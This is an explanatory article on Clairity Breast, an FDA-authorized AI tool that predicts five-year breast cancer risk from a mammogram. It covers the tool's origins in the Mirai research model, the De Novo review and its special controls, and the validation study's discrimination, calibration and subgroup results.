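# Clairity Breast: the first FDA-authorized prediction of breast cancer risk from a mammogram

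## From the Mirai research model to a company, 2016 to 2024

Clairity Breast is software that analyses a routine screening mammogram to estimate a woman's probability of developing breast cancer within five years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized it on 30 May 2025. According to MedTech Dive, it was the first artificial intelligence tool authorized for this purpose; most earlier AI products for mammography look for existing cancers. The radiologist Constance Lehman founded Clairity, the Boston company behind the software. She had earlier helped build Mirai, a research model that estimates the same risk from the same kind of image.

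### Estimating risk before Mirai

Detection software marks tissue that may be cancer today. Lehman told MedTech Dive that the first such system for breast cancer won approval in 1998. *Revealing Mammographic Phenotypes in Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Models* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines risk prediction as estimating the chance that a currently healthy person will develop the disease later. In practice the two overlap. If a biopsy confirms a cancer four months after a mammogram, the cancer was very probably already present at the mammogram, yet a risk model that gave the woman a high score gets credit for "predicting" it. Any accuracy figure for a risk model therefore depends on how researchers treated cancers diagnosed soon after the mammogram.

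Before AI, doctors already estimated breast cancer risk with formulas such as the Gail model, from 1989, and the Tyrer-Cuzick model, from 2004. These formulas calculate a woman's five-year, ten-year or lifetime risk from facts such as her age, her age at first period, her pregnancies, her earlier biopsies and her relatives with breast cancer. Doctors use the result to decide who should get extra imaging or preventive drugs. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, such a formula gives the average risk of women with similar answers, which may be far from an individual woman's risk. The Gail model can also underestimate risk in women with a family history of the disease, according to the same review.

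The formulas also give conflicting results. *Validation of breast cancer risk models by race/ethnicity* (2022) counted a woman as high-risk if her five-year risk was 1.67% or more, and found that the models disagreed for 2.9% to 19.7% of patients. Family history is a weak guide too, because about 85% of women who get breast cancer have none, according to the Breast Cancer Research Foundation's *A Breakthrough in Breast Cancer Prevention* (2025). The foundation, which has a financial stake in Clairity, adds that researchers built the older models mainly on data from white women of European descent and that the models have not worked well for other women.

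A good risk score has two properties, and a model can have one without the other. The first, discrimination, is how well the scores rank women. Suppose a model gives scores of 4% and 2% to two women who later develop cancer, and 3%, 1% and 1% to three who stay healthy. Pairing each woman in the first group with each in the second makes six pairs, and the woman who later develops cancer has the higher score in five of them. The usual measure of discrimination, the area under the curve (AUC), is that fraction, 5/6 or 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

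A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the share of women who develop cancer. If it gives 1,000 women a five-year risk of 3%, about 30 of them should develop cancer in that time. If 60 do, the model underestimates risk, and a doctor who offers MRI above a fixed cut-off will miss women whose true risk is above it. Doubling every score in the five-woman example would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC at 0.83. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence for Image-Based Breast Cancer Risk Prediction Using Attention* describes models like Tyrer-Cuzick as well calibrated across large populations but only moderately good at telling individuals apart.

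Ordinary 2D mammography takes one flat X-ray picture per view. Tomosynthesis, or 3D mammography, takes X-rays from several angles and builds a stack of slices, from which software can compute a flat "synthetic 2D" image. The Mirai team worked with true 2D mammograms, and AJMC (2026) noted that the model still does not use tomosynthesis. At the time of its authorization, Clairity Breast also accepted only 2D images, and only from machines made by Hologic, according to AuntMinnie's *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction*.

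### How Mirai works

Regina Barzilay, an MIT computer scientist who then worked mainly on language processing, was diagnosed with breast cancer in 2014. After finishing treatment in 2016, she found that clinics had no AI for predicting breast cancer risk and decided to build a model, according to *Personalizing the future of breast cancer screening* from the MIT Jameel Clinic, the university's centre for machine learning in health. No large public collection of US mammograms existed, and Durana reports in *Can AI Predict Breast Cancer?* that the team needed nearly two years to find a partner, Massachusetts General Hospital (MGH), which is part of the Mass General Brigham system.

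A first model came out in 2019. The review *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis* gives its AUC as 0.68 from the images alone and 0.70 with traditional risk factors added, compared with 0.62 for the Tyrer-Cuzick model. Mirai, whose name is Japanese for "future", followed in January 2021. *Toward robust mammography-based models for breast cancer risk* (Yala, Mikhael and colleagues, 2021) describes Mirai as a chain of four modules.

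Mirai takes as input the four standard views of a screening mammogram, which show each breast from above (craniocaudal) and from the side at an angle (mediolateral oblique). An image encoder, a common type of neural network called ResNet-18, converts each view separately into a vector (a list of numbers). An aggregator then combines the four vectors and their view labels into a single vector for the whole examination. The aggregator is a transformer, the type of network also used in language models.

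The third module handles missing risk factors. Many hospitals do not record family history or hormonal factors, so the team trained Mirai to predict the Tyrer-Cuzick risk factors from the mammogram. A hospital that has the real values can supply them; otherwise Mirai uses its predictions. On the MGH test set, the five-year AUC was 0.76 either way, which suggests that the mammogram already contains most of the information the questionnaire would add.

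Last comes the additive-hazard layer, which produces a risk for each of the next five years. Five separate models, one for each year, could contradict each other and give a woman a higher risk of cancer within two years than within five. Mirai avoids this by building each year's figure on top of the last. Krasnova, Krylov and Sorokin (2026), in *Beyond AUC*, write the layer as

$$F_k = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{j \le k} \text{ReLU}(w_j^{\top} f + c_j)\Big)$$

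Here $F_k$ is the risk of cancer within $k$ years, $f$ is the vector for the examination, $b$ is a baseline computed from $f$, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so no yearly increment is negative and the cumulative risk never falls. With a baseline of −4 and yearly increments of 0.3, 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the cumulative risks are 2.4%, 2.4%, 2.9%, 3.2% and 3.2%. This design also allows the model to be trained on data from women with only two or three years of follow-up.

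Because cancers are rare, training pushes Mirai's yearly risk increments downward, and an increment that reaches zero seldom rises again. Krasnova and colleagues ran the published version of Mirai on 5,011 Swedish examinations and found that the increments for years three and five were zero in every one. This doesn't impair Mirai's ranking of women by five-year risk, but it means the yearly figures provide little information about when a cancer will appear.

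Yala and colleagues also had to keep the mammography machine from influencing the model's risk scores. Without any correction, another program could tell from the risk score which of two Hologic devices had taken the picture, with an AUC of 0.76. The team added a training penalty for any trace of the device, and that AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. They did not test Mirai on types of machine absent from its training data. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk*, a later study of Mexican women, did so on a small scale and found a C-index (an AUC-like score that covers all the years at once) of 0.63 on Hologic machines and 0.55 on another manufacturer's, with wide margins of error.

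Researchers only partly understand which image features Mirai responds to. Jia and colleagues cut mammograms from NYU Langone Health into small patches, ran them through Mirai's encoder and grouped the patches with similar outputs. Some of the groups linked to higher risk showed features that make biological sense, such as dense tissue and scattered specks of calcium. Others consisted largely of skin markers and the clips that doctors leave in the breast after a biopsy. A clip is relevant to risk because a doctor once saw something worth sampling, but it reflects the patient's medical history rather than a property of the tissue.

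### What the tests of Mirai found

For the 2021 study, the team collected consecutive screening mammograms taken at MGH between 2009 and 2016. They trained the model on 210,819 examinations of 56,786 patients and set aside 7,005 other patients for testing. They then tested it, without retraining, at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden and Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan. The figures below are for Mirai using images alone.

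| Test set | Examinations | Followed by cancer within five years | C-index | One-year AUC | Five-year AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGH | 25,855 | 588 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Karolinska | 19,328 | 1,413 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Chang Gung | 13,356 | 244 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

Tyrer-Cuzick, which the team could compute only at MGH, had a five-year AUC of 0.62 there. The one-year column partly reflects detection of existing cancers, which radiologists do well. At MGH, the radiologists' readings of the same mammograms had an AUC of 0.92 at one year, well above Mirai's, but 0.62 at five years, well below Mirai's. Mirai's advantage is in the later years, which are the ones that matter for a risk score.

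Yala and colleagues also compared the models as a doctor might use them, to identify women at high risk. Among women not diagnosed with cancer in the first six months, they set Mirai's cut-off to raise about as many false alarms as the usual Tyrer-Cuzick rule, which flags women whose lifetime risk is above 20%. Both wrongly flagged about 15% of examinations not followed by cancer. Mirai, given risk factors as well as the mammogram, flagged 41.5% of the examinations that preceded a cancer, compared with 22.9% for Tyrer-Cuzick, but it still missed more than half.

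Risk cut-offs transferred less well between hospitals than rankings of patients did. The image-only cut-off from MGH, a five-year risk of 2.6%, identified 39.7% of future cancers there, 37.4% in Taiwan and 26.0% in Sweden. The team's earlier image model did much worse. Its MGH cut-off identified 0.6% of future cancers in Sweden, although the model ranked patients there fairly well, with a five-year AUC of 0.71.

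A larger validation in 2022 added four hospital systems: Novant and Emory in the United States, Maccabi-Assuta in Israel and Barretos in Brazil. With the original three sites, the data covered 128,793 mammograms from 62,185 patients, according to *Deep Learning Approaches with Digital Mammography for Evaluating Breast Cancer Risk*. The C-index ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 across the hospitals. At Emory, Mirai identified 33.9% of future cancers in Black patients and 40.0% in White patients, The ASCO Post reported, which the researchers described as similar performance. The Emory result mattered because only 5% of the women in the 2021 test set were Black and 1% were Hispanic.

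The team that built the model ran both studies, using old mammograms. The most useful independent test here is the one by Krasnova and colleagues in November 2026, because they excluded every cancer diagnosed in the same calendar year as the mammogram. On the rest of a Swedish dataset, Mirai had a C-index of 0.745 and a five-year AUC of 0.749. The C-index is lower than the 0.81 from Karolinska in 2021, though the two are not strictly comparable because the later study scored each breast separately. It is also well above Tyrer-Cuzick's usual score. Krasnova and colleagues did not test calibration.

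Santeramo, Zubarev and Jug (2026) gave Mirai a harder test in Britain. In *MamaDino*, they matched each woman who developed cancer with healthy women of the same age, so that Mirai could not gain accuracy by inferring age from the mammogram. Mirai's three-year AUC was 0.713 at four screening services and 0.676 at a fifth. Some of its accuracy in ordinary screening populations therefore probably comes from age, which clinics already know.

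### From the laboratory to a company

According to the contributions statement in the 2021 paper, Barzilay and Adam Yala, then a doctoral student at MIT, designed the model. Yala and Peter Mikhael, also of MIT, wrote the software and ran the analysis. Lehman, who worked at MGH, brought the clinical side and the mammograms. She set the research goals with Yala and Barzilay, helped assemble the data and supervised the project jointly with Barzilay. Leslie Lamb, another MGH radiologist, also worked on the datasets.

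Lehman founded Clairity in 2020, the year the team submitted the Mirai paper. Santé Ventures and ACE Global Equity provided early funding, according to AuntMinnie. *Deep Learning Model Translates Imaging Biomarkers to Predict Future Breast Cancer Risk*, a set of 2020 conference slides by Lamb, Yala and colleagues, does not list the company among Lehman's interests. The Mirai paper, published in January 2021, lists it as "Clarity Inc.", evidently a misspelling. The paper calls Lehman "a founder", and Diagnostic Imaging (2025) used "co-founder", but neither names another founder, and most accounts describe Lehman as the sole founder.

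Training a risk model requires mammograms from women whose outcomes five years later are on record, and these are hard to get, as Barzilay had found. Clairity obtained them through the Clairity Consortium, which consists of academic and community centres and the German Mammography Screening Program. AuntMinnie reports that the training set contained more than 450,000 mammograms, while a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) gives 421,499, from 27 facilities in Europe, South America and the United States.

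In 2024 the company hired Jeffrey Luber as chief executive to lead the market launch. He had previously run the testing firms Binx Health and Exact Sciences. In January 2025 the Breast Cancer Research Foundation invested $1 million and announced a second round of funding later that year. Its grants had already supported Yala, Mikhael, Lehman and Barzilay's work on Mirai.

### Is Clairity Breast built on Mirai?

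People often assume that Clairity Breast is based on Mirai. The most direct statement of this is in a table from the website DenseBreast-info, *FDA-Approved AI Tools for Breast Cancer Screening* (2026), which describes the product as "based on the MIRAI model" but gives no source. The table is also unreliable on Mirai itself, which it lists among tools that measure breast density, although Yala and colleagues used a separate model for that.

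Two accounts closer to the product, RSNA's description of its training and the Breast Cancer Research Foundation's announcement of its authorization, do not mention Mirai. According to RSNA, Clairity Breast was trained on mammograms from 27 facilities. Mirai was trained on mammograms from one hospital, so the product is not simply the published Mirai under a new name. These accounts do not rule out that Clairity's engineers started from Mirai's code or design and retrained it.

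MIT and MGH had filed for patent protection on their models by 2019, according to Health Imaging's *AI predicts breast cancer risk 5 years in advance*. The 2021 paper lists two filings on Mirai, "Machine-Learning Model for Predicting Breast Cancer Risk" and "Robust Imaging-based risk models". If Clairity Breast used what those filings cover, the company would ordinarily want a licence from the two institutions, which would formally link the product to their work. Neither Lehman's conflict-of-interest statement in the paper, which mentions the company, nor the research foundation's announcement mentions a licence. One may still exist, since companies can keep such agreements private.

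The documented links between Mirai and Clairity Breast are Lehman, funding from the Breast Cancer Research Foundation, and the finding that a mammogram alone can rank women by five-year risk. No shared code or licence is documented. Lehman has continued to publish about Mirai under that name. *Mammography Study Shows Dynamic Changes of AI Risk Scores* (Hall, June 2026) covers a study that applied Mirai to 158,807 mammograms from 54,014 women, and the RSNA press release on that study identified Lehman as Clairity's chief executive. Such results are evidence about Mirai and cannot replace tests of Clairity Breast.

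### Mirai stays in circulation

Meanwhile, MIT has continued to give Mirai away. By January 2021, MGH had installed it, according to MIT News. Durana later counted 48 hospitals in 22 countries that had tested it. An older copy of the MIT Jameel Clinic page lists 115 hospitals in 29 countries, and the newest lists 136 hospitals in 33 countries, with 3.2 million mammograms. The page is undated, and its count includes hospitals at every stage, even those that only run the model on past images.

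Mirai has no FDA authorization. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Mirai FAQ* describes its use as mainly research, and invites women who want a score for their own mammogram to run the code themselves. Some hospitals have used it with current patients. In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, a US team at a safety-net hospital, which serves many uninsured and low-income patients, ran Mirai right after each mammogram and used the one-year score to select women for a faster work-up. Before that, the team ran Mirai on 114,229 of the hospital's past mammograms and set the high-risk threshold at the top tenth of scores, rather than treating the scores as probabilities.

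## The FDA review and the device class it created, September 2024 to May 2025

On 6 September 2024, the FDA received Clairity's De Novo request to sell Clairity Breast, which appears in FDA documents as Allix5. De Novo is the FDA's route for new types of low- or moderate-risk device. Clairity could not use the most common route for moderate-risk devices, which depends on a comparison with an existing product, because no device on the US market predicted future breast cancer from an image.

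### Why Clairity used the De Novo route

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, need only meet the general controls that apply to all devices. Class II devices, such as dialysis equipment, usually must also meet special controls, which are requirements for that particular type of device. Class III devices, such as mechanical heart valves, generally need premarket approval, which requires the maker to prove that the device is safe and effective.

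Most new class II devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on sale. According to an archived FDA page, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and be at least as safe and effective, but its technology may differ.

Clairity Breast had no predicate with the same intended use. *Diagnostic Devices*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), lists classes for software that detects, diagnoses or triages. These programs assess what an image shows now rather than future risk.

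The law automatically puts a device without a predicate in class III, however low its risk. A De Novo request asks the FDA to move it to class I or II. A maker can file one after a failed 510(k) or, if it concludes that no predicate exists, without filing a 510(k) first. Clairity went straight to De Novo, according to Innolitics' *Allix5*. NIH's *De Novo Pre Submission Meetings* (2023) explains that the FDA then judges the device on its own benefits and risks rather than against a predicate.

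The FDA granted the request, numbered DEN240047, on 30 May 2025, 266 days after receiving it. The law allows 120 days, but the agency's goal is 150 review days, according to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*. Review days exclude the time a company takes to answer a formal request for more information, which can be up to 180 days, so a 266-day review can still meet the goal.

In the granting order, FDA (2025) created a class II device type, "radiological software device to predict future breast cancer risk", under regulation 21 CFR 892.8500. The definition is broader than Clairity's product. It covers software that uses any kind of breast imaging, and it does not specify a five-year period or require a percentage instead of a risk category.

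The order took effect immediately, but the formal regulation can take years to appear. On 9 July 2026, the section on radiology devices in the online Code of Federal Regulations still ended at 892.6510. For another type of radiology AI, the FDA (2026) published its classification notice in June 2026, more than three years after the classification took effect.

"Authorized" is the accurate word for this decision. "Approved" properly refers to class III devices that have passed premarket approval, and "cleared" to devices that have passed a 510(k) comparison. The press often mixes these terms up. Fierce Biotech's *FDA clears first AI tool for breast cancer risk prediction* also used the phrase "de novo clearance". The difference matters to patients because "approved" suggests that Clairity had to meet the standard of proof for class III devices, such as heart valves.

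### What the order permits

The software gives the percentage probability that a woman "will receive a diagnosis of breast cancer or develop breast cancer" within five years. This wording includes cancers already present but undiagnosed on the day of the mammogram.

The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics has republished in full, describes the score as the expected share of women with similar mammograms who will develop breast cancer or receive a diagnosis. The score is therefore a group average, like a Gail or Tyrer-Cuzick score.

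The score does not account for death from other causes. Suppose a woman has a score of 4% and a 20% chance of dying of something else within five years. If both risks are spread evenly over the period, her actual chance of developing breast cancer in that time is about 3.6%. The difference is largest for old or seriously ill women.

The order limits use to bilateral screening mammograms of women with no known breast cancer at the time of the mammogram. It sets no age limits. The software needs all four standard views.

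Under the FDA's order, doctors should consider the score only after the radiologist has finished reading the mammogram. Otherwise a low score might lead the radiologist to dismiss a faint abnormality, and a high score might lead to needless call-backs. The order also rules out using the software to detect or diagnose cancer.

Clairity Breast gives a risk score but does not recommend care. A clinician can compare the score with a threshold from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), a US body whose guidelines shape cancer care and insurance coverage. The FDA's summary gives 1.7% and 3.0% as examples of thresholds for five-year risk. The order does not allow the clinician to base a decision on the score alone.

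The software requires a prescription, including for the company's later sales to women who have not visited their own doctor.

The restriction to 2D images from Hologic machines excludes many mammograms. The order covers two systems, the Lorad Selenia and the Selenia Dimensions, and excludes synthetic 2D images, which are computed from 3D scans. More than 90% of US mammography facilities now have 3D equipment, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2026). A facility that takes only 3D scans cannot use the software as authorized.

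### From image archive to patient record

Clairity Breast works through systems that hospitals already have and has no screen of its own. After a mammogram, the images go to the hospital's image archive (PACS), which sends them to Clairity Breast in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. The software analyses the four views and automatically returns the patient's risk of breast cancer as a percentage through HL7, a standard for exchanging health records. The clinician sees the score alongside the patient's history.

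Because the score arrives automatically, each hospital must keep radiologists from seeing it too early. The FDA's special controls require a warning that the score is not meant to guide the reading of images, but they do not require a technical lock.

### The harms and the special controls

The FDA identified several ways in which this type of software could harm patients, and assigned safeguards to each.

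| Problem | Possible harm | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely high score | Unnecessary imaging or preventive treatment | Clinical testing, software checks, labelling, monitoring |
| Falsely low score | No extra imaging or prevention for a woman who needs it | Clinical testing, software checks, labelling, monitoring |
| Inconsistent scores caused by equipment, settings or image quality | A score that changes when the woman's risk has not | Clinical testing, software checks, labelling, monitoring |
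| Clinician misreads the score or relies on it too much | Wrong risk category and wrong decisions about care | Labelling, monitoring |
| Patient takes "low risk" to mean no risk | Missed routine screening or prevention | Labelling, monitoring |

Clinical testing is the main safeguard against false scores. The maker must set its study design, statistical methods and performance goals in advance, so that it cannot choose a favourable measure after seeing the results. It must also justify the goals clinically, but the special controls set no minimum AUC.

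The test data must be independent of the training data and represent the patients who will use the device. Clairity trained its software on data from 22 sites and tested it at five others in the United States. RSNA gave the number of training facilities as 27, so it may have included the five test sites.

The maker must check calibration across the whole range of risks, because an average can hide large errors. If a model gives half of a group a risk of 1% and the other half 5%, but 3% of each half develops cancer, the average prediction is right even though every score is wrong. The maker must also report discrimination and calibration separately for each study site, imaging system and relevant demographic group.

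The maker must run reproducibility tests to show that the score stays consistent across equipment, settings and patient positioning. Clairity did part of this by simulation. It measured how images of the same women varied between visits, then applied similar changes to the mammograms of 102 other patients and compared the scores. Simulation is cheaper than repeat mammograms and spares women extra radiation, but it can test only the kinds of variation it reproduces.

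Under the software requirements, the maker must describe the algorithm and show that the program checks whether images are good enough to analyse. The label must list compatible images, known limitations, and test results for each subgroup. It must also warn clinicians to consider other information about the patient. The FDA relies on labelling and monitoring alone for the last two problems in the table. These offer little protection against a patient's misreading, since a patient may never see the label.

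### Monitoring after launch

Once the device is on sale, the maker must regularly check how well it works in ordinary use, look for the causes of any change and tell users how well it currently performs. The label must include results from this monitoring. Clairity's plan covers changes to the Hologic machines' hardware and software, and statistics from each site that might reveal "drift", a gradual shift in images or scores.

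This kind of monitoring can quickly reveal a problem such as a software update that doubles the number of high scores at one hospital. Checking whether the predictions are correct takes much longer. For a woman who has a mammogram in December 2025, the full five-year outcome will not be known until December 2030. Until then, Clairity can compare scores with early diagnoses, but these include many cancers that were already present when the mammogram was taken.

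### How the FDA weighed benefit against risk

The FDA concluded that the software's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. One benefit is that the score does not depend on a woman's answers, which may be incomplete or wrong. The agency also judged that Clairity's training data represent US screening patients better than the mostly white groups used to develop traditional risk models. It counted the software's acceptable performance in women with dense breasts as another benefit, because most traditional models ignore breast density.

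All of these benefits concern the quality of risk information. In its main study, Clairity ran the software on old mammograms and checked which women were later diagnosed with cancer. Because no doctor acted on the scores, the study could not show whether using them leads to earlier diagnosis, fewer deaths or more needless scans.

FDA policy allows authorization on this basis. The FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) counts the ability to predict future disease as a possible benefit of a diagnostic device. It also says De Novo devices may not need to offer as much benefit as other devices, because their risks are low to moderate. Under the guidance, theoretical benefits generally do not count, and the FDA did not credit Clairity Breast with saving lives.

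A reasonable argument for this standard is that doctors already act on risk scores, so better scores should lead to better choices. The software also uses a mammogram that the woman has had anyway. But the argument assumes that extra care helps women with high image-based scores as much as it helps women whom doctors select by family history, and Clairity's study did not test that.

The evidence that the software improves on traditional models is also indirect. The FDA called its discrimination "superior" because its AUC of 0.70 exceeded a goal of 0.64, which came from published studies of those models. The main study had no comparator, according to Innolitics. AUCs from different groups of women are hard to compare, partly because a wider spread of ages makes it easier to rank women by risk. A fairer test would calculate the software's score and a traditional model's score for the same women.

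The claim about representative data is also hard to check. In the training set of 365,916 examinations, race was unknown for about 30%, and only about 6% were recorded as coming from Black women.

A more serious problem is that the FDA based its finding of acceptable calibration for Black women, Hispanic women and women with dense breasts on results that included current cancers. It defined these as cancers proven by biopsy within 90 days of a positive reading of the same mammogram. Without them, none of the three groups met the study's calibration criterion. Yet the agency reasoned that the software's benefits and risks are greater for women without a current cancer, since a diagnosis already determines the care of the others. Small numbers of cancers may explain the missed criterion, but the results weaken the case that the software benefits women without a current cancer.

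The FDA was also fairly unconcerned that scores above 5% tended to be too high once it excluded current cancers. It argued that the error would rarely change care, because a woman whose true risk is 4% already exceeds the NCCN's thresholds. That argument is convincing for a yes-or-no decision about MRI, but less so for a woman considering a preventive drug with side effects, since she might take the drug at a risk of 10% but not at 5%. Clairity's submission included no specific information on patients' perspectives.

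### What later makers must do

The FDA can exempt a class II device type from 510(k) review, but it decided not to exempt this one. Anyone who wants to sell a device of this type must first submit a 510(k), and can use Clairity Breast as the predicate. On 24 November 2026, DeepHealth announced 510(k) clearance for a rival device that reads 3D mammograms.

The maker of a later device avoids the De Novo process but still has to meet every special control with data from its own software. It cannot rely on Clairity's accuracy figures, because two models can give the same woman very different scores. The special controls do not require a study of whether the scores improve patients' health, so a rival can enter the market without that evidence, as Clairity did.

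## What the validation evidence shows

The main evidence for Clairity Breast is the pivotal study that Clairity submitted with its De Novo request, described in the FDA's decision summary as republished by Innolitics. The study was retrospective and used 77,511 examinations of 44,112 patients at five US sites that had supplied no training data. The sites were Emory University Hospital Midtown in Atlanta, two Solis Mammography centres in Texas and two University of California, Davis clinics.

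The study counted 1,723 examinations that were followed by a biopsy-proven breast cancer within five years. A woman with two mammograms in the study before her diagnosis counts twice. Black women accounted for 37% of the test examinations, compared with about 6% of the training set, so the study was a fairly demanding test of whether the software works outside the population it was trained on.

### Missing follow-up

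Many women move away or stop attending screening, so their records end before the five years are up. If Clairity had counted all of them as cancer-free, the observed cancer rate would have been too low.

Clairity instead gave each examination a probability of cancer within five years. The probability was 1 if a biopsy confirmed cancer in that time, and 0 if a mammogram or biopsy five or more years later found no cancer. The remaining examinations received a value in between. For example, a woman with a clear mammogram in year three and no later record may have developed cancer in year four and gone to another hospital. If a woman had a clear mammogram in year four and a diagnosis in year six, the cancer may have begun before or after the five-year mark.

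This adjustment raises the cancer rate from 2.2% of examinations (the 1,723 recorded cases) to an average of about 3.2% in the FDA's summary. Nearly a third of the "observed" risk is thus estimated rather than recorded. Methods of this kind generally assume that women who drop out of the records have the same risk as those who stay. If the women who dropped out were at lower risk, the software overestimates risk by more than the published tables show.

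### Ranking with and without current cancers

The study's goal for discrimination was an AUC with its whole 95% confidence interval above 0.64, the benchmark for traditional models. Clairity Breast met this goal with an AUC of 0.70 (0.69 to 0.72).

Clairity then repeated the analysis without the 439 examinations with current cancers. These were only 0.6% of the total but about a quarter of those followed by cancer, and removing them lowered the AUC from 0.70 to 0.66 (0.66 to 0.68). Part of the overall figure therefore reflects cancers that were already there. The software must have ranked these much better than later cancers, with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more by a simple calculation.

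The lower figure, 0.66, is the better guide to how well the software predicts future cancer, because a woman with a suspicious finding is already being sent for further tests by the time a doctor looks at the score. Even 0.66 may be slightly too high, because a tumour that the radiologist missed and another doctor found eight months later does not count as a current cancer.

Excluding current cancers also shrinks the software's lead over traditional models. A questionnaire about family history cannot detect an existing tumour, so a traditional model's AUC should barely change with the exclusion. The software's lead over the 0.64 benchmark is then about 0.02 instead of 0.06. Even that lead is uncertain, because Clairity did not run a traditional model on the same women. *Mirai outperforms Tyrer-Cuzick in breast cancer prediction* (Allegretto, 2025) reports a comparison presented by Georgia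 Spear of Northwestern Medicine, but it tested Mirai rather than Clairity Breast.

### How the calibration test works

To test calibration, Clairity sorted the examinations by score into ten equal groups, or tenths. It then compared the average predicted risk in each group with the adjusted observed rate, using a statistic of this form:

$$G=\sum_{d=1}^{10}\frac{(\bar{p}_d-\hat{o}_d)^2}{v_d}$$

Here $\bar{p}_d$ is the average prediction in group $d$, $\hat{o}_d$ is the observed rate and $v_d$ is the statistical uncertainty (variance) of that rate. A large $G$ means the predictions agree poorly with the observed rates.

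The usual version of this test assumes that the model is perfectly calibrated, and a small p-value is evidence against that. Clairity used a modified version that assumes the error in every group is as large as a tolerance fixed in advance, so a small p-value, below 0.025, is evidence that the errors are within tolerance on average. This makes sense for a large study, in which the usual test would reject a model over trivial errors. But how well calibrated a model must be to pass depends on the tolerances, which the FDA's summary shows only as lines on a plot.

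With all cancers included, the software passed easily (p < 0.0001). Without current cancers it passed narrowly (p = 0.0174). These are the results for the second analysis:

| Tenth of examinations, by score | Average predicted risk | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.91% | 0.64% |
| 2 | 1.14% | 1.08% |
| 3 | 1.41% | 1.10% |
| 4 | 1.68% | 1.80% |
| 5 | 1.99% | 2.34% |
| 6 | 2.32% | 2.37% |
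| 7 | 2.89% | 2.74% |
| 8 | 3.61% | 3.75% |
| 9 | 4.45% | 4.24% |
| 10 (highest) | 8.65% | 5.73% |

The software's predictions for the first nine groups were accurate to within 0.35 percentage points. In the top tenth, it predicted about 87 cancers per 1,000 examinations, but about 57 occurred. That group contributes roughly 83 of the 95 points in $G$, estimated from the published confidence intervals. The software still passed because the test pools all ten groups.

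Current cancers explain the gap between predicted and observed risk. With them included, the top tenth of women had a predicted risk of 9.05% and an observed risk of 9.19%. A woman's risk falls once a radiologist has found nothing suspicious, but the software does not take the radiologist's reading into account.

The FDA accepted that high scores can overestimate risk, because women with these scores would exceed the usual thresholds for extra care even if the error were corrected. But it required a caution on the label and with the score. On the label, every score above 5% is classed as high-risk, with a warning that such scores may be considerably too high, particularly above 10%.

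### A worked example

The table allows a rough estimate of what a threshold would mean in practice. Of 1,000 examinations of women without a current cancer, about 26 will be followed by a cancer within five years.

About 300 of the 1,000 examinations will have a score above 3%. Around 14 of these will precede a cancer, a rate of 46 in 1,000, and around 286 will not. The other 700 will precede about 12 cancers. A 3% threshold therefore flags about 30% of examinations and picks out about 53% of later cancers. Flagging 30% at random would pick out about 30% of the cancers, so the score does better than chance, but this threshold still misses nearly half of them.

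A threshold of 1.7% flags between 600 and 650 of the 1,000 examinations, including 21 or 22 of the 26 cancers. It misses few cancers mainly because it flags most women. These figures are estimates from group averages, since the FDA's summary does not give the number of examinations on each side of a threshold.

### Results by subgroup

The main analyses for White and Black patients, with current cancers included, met both the discrimination and calibration goals, but the wider subgroup results were more mixed. In this table, "yes" means the calibration test gave a p-value below 0.025.

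| Group | Examinations | AUC, all cancers | AUC, without current cancers | Calibration shown, all cancers | Calibration shown, without current cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 34,743 | 0.73 | 0.68 | Yes | Yes |
| Black | 28,931 | 0.67 | 0.63 | Yes | No |
| Hispanic | 7,617 | 0.70 | 0.67 | Yes | No |
| Asian | 5,735 | 0.72 | 0.69 | No | No |
| Under 50 | 20,156 | 0.68 | 0.64 | No | No |
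| 50 to 64 | 35,310 | 0.69 | 0.65 | Yes | No |
| 65 and over | 22,045 | 0.68 | 0.64 | No | No |
| Dense breasts | 30,912 | 0.69 | 0.65 | Yes | No |
| Breast implants | 1,738 | 0.73 | 0.63 | No | No |

The FDA suggested three possible reasons for the failures: Clairity ran so many tests that some could fail by chance, some groups had too few women or cancers, or the software does not work well enough in some groups. The most plausible reason varies by group.

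Only 21 examinations of women with implants preceded a cancer, so the AUC estimate for this group is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.87. The label and the score output both carry a warning that the software's effectiveness has not been demonstrated in these women. Among Asian women, 100 examinations preceded a cancer, which is also a small number.

The same explanation is weak for women aged 65 and over, because 749 of their examinations were followed by cancer, more than in either younger group. It doesn't fit women under 50 well either. With current cancers excluded, their p-value was 0.96. In this test, a p-value that close to 1 suggests that the errors were larger than the tolerances, which is worse than failing to show that they were small. This is one result among many and could be due to chance. But RSNA's *AI Tops Density in Predicting Breast Cancer Risk* (2025)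 quotes Lehman proposing a baseline mammogram at 30 to find high-risk women early, and the pivotal study gives little reason to trust the exact percentages at that age.

The AUC is also slightly lower within each of the three age groups than overall, so some of the software's ability to rank women probably comes from signs of age in the image, as with Mirai.

The AUC was lower for Black women than for any other racial or ethnic group. With current cancers excluded, it was 0.63 (0.59 to 0.66) for Black women and 0.68 (0.66 to 0.70) for White women. Clairity's goal for the main analyses was 0.64, so the estimate for Black women fell below it. Small numbers don't convincingly explain the lower AUC, because the study still had 536 examinations of Black women that preceded a cancer after the exclusion, compared with 591 of White women.

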